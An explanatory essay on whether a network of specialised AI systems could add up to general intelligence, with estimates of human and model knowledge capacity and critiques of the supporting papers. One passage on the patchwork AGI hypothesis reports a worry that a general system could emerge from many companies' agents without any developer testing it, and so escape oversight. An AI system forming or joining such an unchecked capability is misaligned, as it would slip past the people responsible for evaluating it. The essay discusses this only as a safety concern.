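# Could a network of specialised AI systems cover general human knowledge, and would there be enough computing power to run it?

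## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, though authors disagree about exactly where to set the bar and what form such a system would take. Most discussions assume a single, very capable model. Some researchers argue that AI could instead become general by dividing up knowledge, as human societies do. Nobody practises organic chemistry, patent law, veterinary medicine and bridge design all at a professional level, but a large city can supply all four because its residents specialise in different subjects. Developers would likewise build many specialists, which are AI systems that each need to work well in only one domain, and connect them into a network that could answer questions no member could answer alone. The most confident supporters of this view think the cost of hardware is the only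 serious obstacle left.

The argument rests on four premises, and any one of them could fail while the others held:

1. Human knowledge divides into domains that a learner can master more or less separately.
2. Developers can build a competent specialist for each domain.
3. They can join the specialists without losing much of what each one knows.
4. The hardware for the whole network will be affordable by some date.

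If the joining premise is false, developers will have useful but separate tools, but if only the hardware premise is false, the network is still feasible and will just arrive late. Even if all four premises are true, a general model, meaning one trained model that people use across many domains, might do the same work more cheaply. Advocates therefore need to explain why anyone would build the network, and the reasons they give have changed a good deal over forty years.

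### Basic terms

Most current AI systems that work with language are neural networks, which are very long calculations containing adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters store what the network has learned, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions of them or more. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word.

Training sets the model's parameters. In its basic form, the model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. Inference means running the finished model. A developer pays for a training run once, but pays for inference every time somebody asks a question. Engineers measure both kinds of work in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. FLOP per second measures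 a machine's speed.

An agent is a model running in a loop. The model picks an action, such as a web search or a short program, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and continues towards its goal. Two components connect the specialists in a network. A router selects which specialist receives a question. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results.

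### One question, three arrangements

Writers on this subject often treat a network of specialists, a mixture of experts and a swarm as the same thing. The differences become fairly clear with a question that crosses two domains. Suppose a maker of generic medicines wants to sell a drug before its patent expires. The patent covers one particular salt of the drug, and the company hopes to show that the patent is invalid because choosing that salt was obvious. The legal test is whether a skilled chemist would have found the choice obvious at the time of the patent application. A lawyer needs a chemist to answer that, but must first frame the question correctly for the chemist, including the date.

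In a network of specialists, an orchestrator receives the company's question and gets the legal test from a patent-law specialist. It sends the test to a chemistry specialist, along with the literature chemists had published before the application. It then sends the chemical answer back to the patent-law specialist, which applies the test. Each specialist has its own parameters, and only messages pass between them. If the orchestrator leaves the date out of its message, it gets a competent answer about what chemists find obvious today instead of what was obvious to them at the time of the application. The chemistry specialist lacks the legal knowledge to detect this error.

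A mixture of experts is a single model in which some layers contain many groups of parameters, called "experts", and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. The token for "salt" may pass through different experts from the token for "obvious". *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes an early translation system of this type, which selected several experts from a pool of thousands for each fragment of a sentence. Its experts specialised during training in odd details of syntax and meaning, which don't match human professions such as chemist or lawyer. Developers also train the router and experts together, so a hospital could not replace a "medical expert" with a better one.

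A swarm puts many agents, usually copies of one model, on the patent question at the same time. A hundred copies might each search a different set of old journals for mentions of the salt. Or they might each draft a complete answer while a checker keeps the draft it scores highest, a method known as best-of-N. The swarm reads more and makes more attempts than one agent could, but it has no more built-in knowledge than a single copy. If training left the model with a wrong idea of patent law, every copy has it.

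In practice the arrangements overlap. A developer can make identical copies of one model work as specialists by giving them different instructions, tools and documents. A mixture of experts can also be a member of a network or a swarm. But evidence about one arrangement may not apply to another. A successful mixture of experts does not prove that separately built specialists can cooperate, and a swarm may finish a job quickly without covering any new domain.

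### General ability from narrow parts

The idea that general ability can come from limited components is much older than language models. Its best-known advocate was Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, each mindless by itself. He called them agents, though they are far simpler than today's AI agents. His running example is a child building a tower of blocks, which no single process can do alone. A process named Builder chooses where the tower starts, adds blocks and determines when the tower is high enough. To add a block, Builder relies on Find, Get and Put, which rely in turn on See, Grasp, Move and Release.

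Minsky came to this view through engineering. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, traces it to a robot that Minsky, his collaborator Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s. The robot looked at a structure of children's blocks through cameras and copied it with a mechanical hand. It could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone, and also needed knowledge of which objects it was likely to see. No single method worked well on its own. The conventional view at the time, which Singh illustrates with a 1962 remark by the AI pioneer Allen Newell, was that a problem solver should be a "single personality" carrying one context wherever it went. Minsky and Papert concluded that such a problem solver would be overwhelmed by subtasks. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, the closing section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky attributes the power of intelligence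 to "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle", because a person has other methods to turn to when one fails.

This supports the general principle more than it supports the argument about specialists. Minsky's agents are about the size of a subroutine in a computer program. Singh reports that few people had tried to implement much of the theory. He also warns against taking the word "society" literally, because individual humans are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are not. A human society is therefore a weaker precedent than it looks. The chemist and the lawyer in the patent dispute both speak English, understand what a deadline is, and can sort out a misunderstanding over the telephone.

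Minsky thought that expertise was easier to program than common sense. A program of 1956 solved hard problems in mathematical logic and another of 1961 solved college-level calculus, and neither contained more than about a hundred facts, yet robots that could stack blocks arrived only in the 1970s. He explained that an expert needs a large amount of knowledge, but of only a few varieties. Once a lawyer or a doctor has a suitable way of representing cases, further cases of the same sort are easy to learn. Common sense draws on many more varieties of knowledge, each with its own representation, and needs "more complicated management systems" to keep them in order. This is encouraging for the premise that developers can build specialists, but it casts doubt on the premise that they can join them, because combining experts does not obviously produce the ordinary judgement an orchestrator needs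 to decide which expert to ask and what that expert has to know before answering.

### From agents to services

K. Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, worked with much larger units. He described AI systems as providers of services, such as translation, image recognition or engineering design, and argued that a sufficiently comprehensive set of services would amount to general intelligence without a single general agent at its centre. A service that develops new services is central to his scheme, because it means the network does not have to cover everything in advance. When a task arrives for which no service exists, the system can build one, and Drexler counts this capacity to extend itself as the generality that matters.

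Drexler based his case for dividing the work on the structure of knowledge. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations depend on one another very little, so different people can learn them in parallel. Even the manager of a chemical plant, who coordinates all four, needs only a limited part of what each specialist knows. Drexler argued that because such bodies of knowledge are loosely coupled, machines should learn them in a loosely coupled way too.

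He also sketched how tasks could find their way to services. He pictured all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile covering a region of it. Broad services are large tiles, and gaps are services that nobody has built yet. To use the picture in practice, a neural network turns the description of a task into a list of numbers, a vector *q*, and the system holds a vector *k* for every service. It then computes the cosine similarity of each pair:

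cos(*q*, *k*) = (*q* · *k*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*k*‖)

In a space of many dimensions, two random vectors almost always score close to 0, so a score well above 0 indicates that a task and a service are related. The task goes to the service that scores highest. This seems adequate for a request to translate a letter. The patent dispute is harder because it lies between two tiles and the nearest one covers only half of it, so something has to divide the question before the matching can start.

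The weak point in this reasoning is the step from people to machines. Humans specialise because they learn slowly and have one lifetime, but these limits don't apply to a model that can be trained on a library of text in weeks. Drexler had expected diminishing returns from trying to make one system cover all human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what generalisation on that scale could mean. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) admits that he had no idea how strong and general large language models would become, and that training models on "everything" at once has proved unexpectedly powerful.

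In that later essay, Drexler makes the argument again, this time based on cost. The computation *C* needed to train a model grows with its number of parameters *N* multiplied by the number of training tokens *D*. Training is most efficient when *D* grows in proportion to *N*, so *C* grows with *N*². A model with 500 billion parameters takes as much computation to train as 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each. The smaller models have 10 or 100 times as many parameters in total, and he estimates that they process 10 to 100 times as much per dollar once they are running.

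The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on having enough specialist text. Each of the 100 models trains on a tenth as many tokens as the large one, so together they need ten times as many. The 10,000 smallest models together need 100 times as many. Many fields may not have that much specialist text. If the models instead all learn the same grammar and general background, a good part of their combined capacity holds duplicates. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a domain with a short period of further training, avoids some of the training, as Drexler notes. Whether specialists learn their domains better than a general model does is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

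Developers have mostly gone on building larger general models despite the apparently favourable economics of specialised ones. Drexler attributes this to the difficulty of bringing the necessary people together. The people who could assemble and check a cardiology model work in hospitals, while the people who know how to train one work in AI companies, and it has been easier to spend more capital than to get the two groups to cooperate. He expects AI assistants to remove that barrier by guiding domain experts through the training and coordinating the finished specialist models. Large models would remain as orchestrators, with generality as their specialty. This is a considerable retreat from a system with no general member, but it partly answers Minsky's worry because the model that receives the questions would have broad everyday knowledge.

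Drexler's evidence for the shift is weaker than his argument for it. One of his examples is Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Some of the packages contain trained models, but most of the system appears to be conventional software and stored data, which makes it a better example of one general model using many tools than of a network of specialised AI systems. To support his claim that the whole industry is reorganising around orchestration, he reproduces an AI-generated summary that he had not verified, and he asks readers not to cite its figures as facts.

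### Patchwork AGI and the price of generality

Researchers at Google DeepMind gave the idea its current name, the patchwork AGI hypothesis, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The hypothesis is that general capability may first appear in a group of coordinated agents, none of which is general. The researchers see this as a safety problem because a general system formed from many companies' agents might escape notice. Developers test individual models before release, but no developer would have built or tested the whole system. The researchers argue that this possibility deserves preparation, but they report no experiment in which such a system appeared.

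The paper illustrates the mechanism with a financial report. Agent A, an orchestrator, sends Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends, and Agent A writes the summary. No agent could have produced the report alone, but what they pool is largely access to tools. A single general model with a search engine, a document reader and permission to run code might manage the whole job. If so, the example would show a convenient division of labour but little about where generality comes from.

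The economic reasoning is the more distinctive part. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model is too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. That demand supports a growing number of specialised agents, and then routers and orchestrators to direct them. Common protocols make the agents easier to connect. Tomašev and colleagues name two, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which gives models a standard way to reach outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different makers exchange tasks. On this account, a general system could grow without anyone planning it, as companies cut costs. It could also arrive abruptly if someone added a much better orchestrator to an existing network of agents. The speed depends on how hard it is to deploy an agent, so affordable hardware alone would not determine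 when a general system arrives.

A business gains from using specialists when their fees plus the cost of coordinating them come to less than the general model's fee. Tomašev and colleagues concede that if frontier models became much cheaper, specialists might cost only slightly less. Cheap computing, which the hardware premise requires, could then weaken the motive for building the network. In *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a saving of $100,000 a year from using specialists would shrink to about $1,600 after three years, but the staff time needed to select, test and connect them would not shrink in the same way. Companies may respond to lower prices by running far more work, which could keep the total saving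 from shrinking. The economic argument is strongest for very large volumes of routine tasks, which are not the first place to look for general intelligence.

The hypothesis also requires the network to reach generality before any individual model does. In support of this, Tomašev and colleagues observe that models combine doctoral-level reasoning with embarrassing mistakes, and that most could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The second observation has dated quickly. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, reported a figure of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). A single model now looks more likely to reach generality first than it did, though this does not refute the hypothesis.

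Gharbawi reaches a similar conclusion by analogy in *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog. He cites ant colonies, the brain's neurons and human societies as cases where limited parts produce intelligent wholes. He accepts that existing distributed AI systems lack the agency and intentionality that general intelligence would require, and he reports the objection that subsystems may drift into conflicting goals. Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives of agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than large organisations of people. Their routes start after AGI exists, though, so the members of such a collective could be general from the start, rather than specialists that achieve generality only together.

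### What "computational limits" has meant

People who say that computational limits prevent such a network may mean different things. Some mean that there are no sufficiently powerful machines, or too few of them. That is a question of FLOP per second, and Drexler approached it by asking whether a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second could exceed the basic functional capacity of a human brain. Others mean that the machines exist but nobody can afford to run them for this purpose. This obstacle weakens as long as prices keep falling. By Genewein and colleagues' estimate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

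A claim that is harder to answer is that some problems are beyond any feasible computer, whatever it costs. Minsky gives the example of a machine that designs a bridge by trying every possible arrangement of boards. He supposes there are a thousand ways to join two boards, a million ways to join three and a billion ways to join four. Each extra board multiplies the work by a thousand, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only one more board in the same time. Falling prices help very little when the work grows this fast. Minsky's remedies are to split the problem into smaller ones and, better still, to know the answer already, which makes the search unnecessary. A specialist system that holds the relevant engineering knowledge in its parameters can skip most of the arrangements. How far a network could rely on this depends on how much there is to know.

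## How much human domain knowledge there is to cover

Knowledge has no natural unit that fits both the date of a treaty and a surgeon's sense of when to stop cutting, so researchers have measured narrower things, such as how much one adult remembers or how many patterns a chess master recognises. The most useful estimates are in bits, because researchers can also measure what a model stores in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely answers. Picking one city out of 200 equally likely ones takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

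### What people know

The best-known estimate of how much one person remembers comes from *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986). Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, based it on what people could recall or recognise rather than on the structure of the brain. As *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes, he gathered experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory counted. A comparison group that had never seen the material showed how much an intelligent person could guess. Dividing the information retained by the study time gave about two bits per second, whatever the material.

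Two bits a second for 16 waking hours a day comes to about 3 billion bits over 70 years. Landauer also made estimates that allowed for forgetting, and others based on how much memory particular tasks require. His results clustered around a billion bits (10⁹), or 125 megabytes, a figure Merkle considers accurate only to within a factor of ten.

Estimates based on the brain's hardware are far higher. Merkle cites counts of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Even at one bit each, they would hold at least ten thousand times Landauer's figure. The estimates need not conflict, because most of the brain's hardware may serve purposes other than storage. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly because they have so much spare capacity. After Hunter (1988) published a response, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities*, Landauer stated the limits of his claim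 in the title of his reply: *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

Most of that billion bits is knowledge from outside work, such as faces, songs and the way to the station. Research on chess gives some idea of how large the professional part might be. In 1973 Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin built a program called MAPP, which imitated a player rebuilding a position after a brief look at the board. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the program picked out a conspicuous piece and tried to recognise the cluster around it as a familiar pattern, or chunk. It kept symbols for at most seven chunks in short-term memory, then decoded them to rebuild the position. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its performance and concluded that a master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Most later writers quote 50,000.

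Five pieces, each of one of 12 kinds and on one of 64 squares, take at most 48 bits to describe. At that size, 50,000 chunks take 2.4 million bits, about a quarter of one per cent of Landauer's total. This figure leaves out what a master knows to do after recognising a pattern. The psychologist Dennis Holding also disputed the number of chunks, which depends partly on whether a player stores a formation once or separately for each part of the board. Later experiments by Fernand Gobet and Simon supported separate storage, because players remembered mirror images of positions less well than the originals.

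A network also needs a list of domains. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, rates about 1,000 occupations on 33 broad areas of knowledge, such as chemistry or law and government. It shows how much chemistry a job requires but doesn't contain the chemistry itself. Its occupational categories are also broad, so patent lawyers and divorce lawyers share the single entry "Lawyers".

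The most ambitious attempt to write down human knowledge was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His staff entered everyday knowledge by hand as statements in formal logic, for example that a person cannot be in two places at once. After about forty years Cyc held roughly 30 million of these statements, and common estimates are that it took 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat had hoped that it would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. It never did, although some companies and government agencies used it. Language models later learned a lot of everyday knowledge from ordinary text.

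If we guess that each assertion carries about 50 bits, Cyc held 1.5 billion bits, close to Landauer's figure for one adult. A simple shortage of facts may therefore not explain Cyc's disappointing outcome. Minsky had expected common sense to be hard because it combines so many kinds of knowledge, and Cyc's history fits that explanation fairly well.

### What a model can store

To measure how much a language model stores, researchers need text whose information content they know exactly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated short biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which uses the same test, counts about 47.6 bits in each biography, excluding the name. The birth date accounts for about 16 of those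 bits, because there were 12 × 28 × 200 possible dates.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on the biographies. They used each model's remaining errors in predicting the text to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. This was about 2 bits per parameter across models of many sizes and shapes. They also cite evidence that models can use knowledge stored this way to answer questions, not just recite the original sentences.

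Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random sequences instead of facts. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, so they counted the bits saved by compression as the amount memorised. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision held no data.

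Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between 2 and 3.6. A model trained on biographies has to connect a name, often spread over several tokens, with facts that appear in many different sentences, while a model trained on random strings only has to continue a fixed sequence. The training schedules also differed, and training does not necessarily find the best parameter values.

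Later experiments have widened the range. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the compression method to small models that predict one label from four tokens and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. That figure is the storage their training achieved, and different training might achieve more.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that could perfectly learn a set of up to 49,920 random facts. With every parameter counted, storage levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result. The number of facts grew exponentially with the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent a token. This doesn't show that large models can store more knowledge with few extra parameters, because each person or place in the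 data had its own row in a table of parameters, and for the largest set this table made up 99% of the model.

How much knowledge a model holds also depends on its training, numerical precision and architecture. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits after training did not reduce storage, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. A mixture of 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model of the same total size, even though it used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time.

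### A billion bits for each of 1,000 occupations

These figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose each of 1,000 occupations needs a full billion bits, and no two share any knowledge. The total is

1,000 × 10⁹ = 10¹² bits,

and at 2 bits per parameter, storing it takes

10¹² ÷ 2 = 5 × 10¹¹ parameters, or 500 billion.

Divided equally among 1,000 specialists, that is 500 million parameters each, before any allowance for a shared language and general background. The total changes with the storage rate:

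| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Parameters for 10¹² bits |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 280 billion |
| Basareh and colleagues, random facts | 2.04–2.19 | 460–490 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 500 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 1 trillion |
| Song and Ye, single labels | 0.785 | 1.3 trillion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, parameters rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 1.4 trillion |

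All of these sizes are feasible. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 openly released models, including one with 1.6 trillion parameters. If the assumptions behind the example are roughly right, the amount of storage needed does not rule the project out.

Assuming no overlap makes the total too high. If nine tenths of what a professional remembers is common to everyone, the network can store that part once and needs only about 10¹¹ bits, or 50 billion parameters. But 1,000 occupations may be far too few. If each contains 50 specialities with 100 million distinct bits each, the total is 5 × 10¹² bits, or 2.5 trillion parameters. These two estimates differ fifty-fold, though their assumptions are equally plausible.

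Landauer's figure also leaves out everything that professionals look up. A lawyer remembers a small part of the law and relies on a library for the rest. Basareh and colleagues report a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise Wikidata, a public database of facts. That is twice the size of the whole example, and Wikidata contains little of what a lawyer or an engineer knows how to do. The estimate is probably too high, because Lu and colleagues measured models after 50 to 200 passes through the data and found that recall kept improving up to 1,000 passes. A specialised AI system can also use a library. Li cites research in which models failed on obscure facts from memory but succeeded when they could retrieve a document.

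Training models on this knowledge may be harder than providing enough parameters to store it. A synthetic biography holds 48 bits in roughly 70 tokens. At that density, 10¹² bits would take 21 billion biographies, and showing a model each one 1,000 times would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Morris and colleagues mention a recent 8-billion-parameter model that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about a hundredth as many. Denser text would reduce the number of tokens needed. Fewer exposures would too, but they would require more parameters.

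Most knowledge appears only rarely in real training text, as Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) observe in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, and specialist knowledge is presumably rarer than most. Useless text also reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of junk with one part of useful text, a model that met each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less of the useful material than it did without the junk. Marking the useful text with its source reduced the loss to a factor of two. Developers can also increase how often a model meets each fact by having a model reword the same document, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with some of their biographies.

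Li's results suggest that better engineering has not reduced the number of parameters a model needs to recall obscure facts. He wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, excluding any that a model could answer by reasoning. The share answered correctly rose with the logarithm of a model's size, so each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of percentage points. Newer models did not score measurably better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly on tests of reasoning. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number in use at one time. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name a computer scientist's field and one of their real works if the scientist had only 10 to 50 citations. A network that has to answer such questions will need either a very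 large number of parameters or good access to documents.

Rewording and retrieval both require that somebody wrote the knowledge down. Much expertise is tacit, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but cannot fully put into words. Chess masters could not list their 50,000 patterns, so psychologists had to infer the number from experiments. Merkle points out that Landauer, who counted remembered material, did not measure what a person learns by learning to ride a bicycle. Other knowledge is written down but kept private, such as a chemical company's records of failed reactions. Adding parameters doesn't help in either case, because the developer has nothing to train on. Machines can sometimes acquire tacit knowledge in other ways. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. But AlphaZero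 could play millions of games quickly and had a clear result after each one, and a program learning to notice that a patient is about to deteriorate has neither advantage.

### Testing for coverage

Since nobody can list everything a general system should know, evaluators test a sample. The best-known sample is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in early 2025. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions with short answers that a computer can check, and the organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed. The exam has 2,500 questions, about two fifths of them in mathematics. The strongest models scored below 10% at first, which was likely given how the questions were selected. By November 2025, Google had reported a score of 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools.

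Models lose some marks because of errors in the exam itself. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, then checked the whole exam with specialists and several models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The average score of eight leading models rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on the revised exam, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Models helped to check and correct the questions, so some corrections may favour answers that models tend to give.

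The uncertain group matters for a claim of general coverage because it includes doubtful questions from fields that depend on convention or judgement. Zhai and colleagues confined their repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where specialists can settle what is correct. An exam of this kind therefore best tests the knowledge that is easiest to write down and check.

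Even with a perfect set of questions, we would still have to decide how to combine the results. A network that scores 100% in nine fields and zero in patent law averages 90%, but it cannot settle the dispute over the drug's salt. Small weaknesses also compound when a job spans several fields. If a job needs correct work in five fields and the network gets each right 90% of the time, independently, it completes 59% of such jobs.

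Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that penalises uneven ability. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, he uses the generalised mean

AGIₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 the harmonic mean. Two scores of 60 give 60 at every value of *p*, but scores of 100 and 20 give 60 when *p* is 1, about 45 when it is 0 and about 33 when it is −1. Fourati's final score is the average of AGIₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

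He applied it to results Hendrycks and colleagues had published for ten mental abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning, memory and vision. GPT-4's score fell from 27%, the ordinary average, to 7%, and GPT-5's fell from 58% to 24%. Much of GPT-5's drop came from its score of zero for storing new long-term memories.

The exact numbers deserve little weight. The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001. A system with nine scores of 100 and one zero has a geometric mean of 16. Replacing the zero with 1 would give 63, although the system would be no more capable. The measure can also be too strict a test of general intelligence. A deaf person might score zero for auditory processing, and the harmonic mean would then put that person's general intelligence close to zero.

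His broader point still applies to a network of specialists. O*NET lists occupations, so a developer working through it would never come across storing new memories as a domain to fill. If all 1,000 specialists are language models of the same kind, they may all lack the same ability, and adding a specialist in another profession will not supply it.

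## Many specialists compared with one general model

A general model with a trillion parameters can store as much knowledge as 1,000 specialists with a billion each, so specialists have no advantage in storage. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that specialists do have an advantage in learning, because a single model has to compromise between tasks and needs far more training examples than specialists do. The simplest form of what they call "agentic AI" is a router that sends each question to one specialist.

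### The average trap

Training tries to minimise a model's loss, a measure of its errors. A specialist in task *k* ends up at θₖ, the parameter values that suit that task best. A general model has to settle on one set of values, θ, that minimises the average loss over all tasks, with task *k* counting for a share αₖ. Near the best point for a task, the loss grows with the square of the distance from it. The general model's average loss therefore exceeds the specialists' by about

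Σₖ (αₖ / 2) ‖θ − θₖ‖²,

where the distance counts for more in directions that harm task *k* more. Liao and colleagues call this penalty the average trap.

Suppose a model has one parameter, which works best at 0 for patent law and at 1 for chemistry. If both tasks are equally common and equally sensitive to the parameter, the general model settles at 0.5 and is mediocre at both. If chemistry is three times as sensitive, the model settles at 0.75, and most of the lost performance is in patent law.

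With a second parameter, the model no longer has to compromise. It can use the first for patent law and the second for chemistry, because the wording of a question usually shows which subject it belongs to. Liao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each task has a single best setting nearby and that any step away from it increases the loss. But large neural networks have more parameters than they need, so many different settings do equally well on a given task, and one of those settings may also be among the best for every other task.

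Liao and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't satisfy the assumption. They argue that the penalty remains as long as the tasks pull the parameters in conflicting directions. Researchers have observed such conflicts when training one model on several tasks. But tasks can conflict during training and still share a good solution at the end. In the next step of their own argument, Liao and colleagues assume a model large enough to fit all its training examples exactly. Such a model has no penalty on its training data, because one setting of the parameters fits every task at once.

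The comparison also favours the specialists on size. Each specialist in the proof has as many parameters as the general model, so 1,000 of them have 1,000 times as many in total. A fairer test would give the network and the general model the same total number of parameters.

### How many examples each side needs

The other half of the theory concerns data. Suppose the questions in one domain vary in *d* independent ways, and the questions in all domains together vary in *D* ways, where *D* is much larger. With *N* training examples, Liao and colleagues put a specialist's error at roughly N^(−1/d) and a general model's at N^(−1/D). To cut its error to a tenth, the specialist therefore needs 10^d times as many examples, and the general model needs 10^D times as many. If *d* is 2 and *D* is 10, those factors are 100 and 10 billion.

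The rate for the general model comes from a worst case. The statistician Charles Stone proved in 1982 that error falls about this slowly when a learner has to cover a whole *D*-dimensional space with almost no prior information about the pattern to be learned. But Liao and colleagues describe a world in which each task occupies only a thin region of the space, like a wire running through a room. Although the room has three dimensions, one number is enough to give a position along the wire.

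A very simple general learner can use this by finding the training example most similar to a new question and copying its answer. If that example is on the same wire as the question, the error depends on how closely the examples are spaced along the wire, and the size of the room hardly matters. One learner thus gets the specialists' rate without a router. It has trouble where wires cross or run close together, but a router would find those questions hard too.

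Language models must find some structure of this kind. Large ones represent each token with thousands of numbers, so 1,000 is a low value for *D*. With 15 trillion training tokens as *N*, the formula gives an error of 0.97, compared with 1 for a single example. A model that learned this slowly would be almost useless, which suggests that the formula doesn't describe real language models.

The theory also treats domains as nearly separate. Liao and colleagues relax this by assuming that all tasks share a fraction γ of what each requires, which reduces the penalty to (1 − γ) of its full size. If 90% is shared, a tenth of the penalty remains. This adjustment omits a benefit to the general model, which learns the shared part from every task's examples. If 1,000 specialists are trained from scratch on equal shares of the data, each learns the shared part from only a thousandth of it. Fine-tuning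 the specialists from a general model avoids this, but someone has to build that model first. Liao and colleagues also assume plentiful data for every task, which is doubtful because specialist text is scarce.

Liao and colleagues' main results assume that the router makes almost no mistakes. Without this assumption, their bound on a neural router's error rate grows with √(K/M), where *K* is the number of specialists and *M* is the number of examples used to train the router, so quadrupling the number of specialists doubles the bound. Mistakes also do more harm as specialists become narrower, because the wrong specialist has less knowledge that could help. Their formula doesn't establish their conclusion that some intermediate number of specialists is best. They label its first term, which is proportional to *K*, as decreasing when *K* increases, but it could decrease only if a finer division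 also made each task simpler, and the formula doesn't specify how much simpler.

Specialists would therefore outperform a general model if domains shared little, data were plentiful, routing were easy and the general model couldn't recognise which domain it was in. At least the last condition fails for language models, because they can recognise the domain.

### Whether abilities compete

If the average trap were severe, models that are better at one subject should tend to be worse at others. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute provides some evidence on this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), using a method from the study of human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a common factor, *g*, to explain it.

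Krakauer collected scores for 39 language models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Scores existed for only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs, so his main analysis covers 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation between models.

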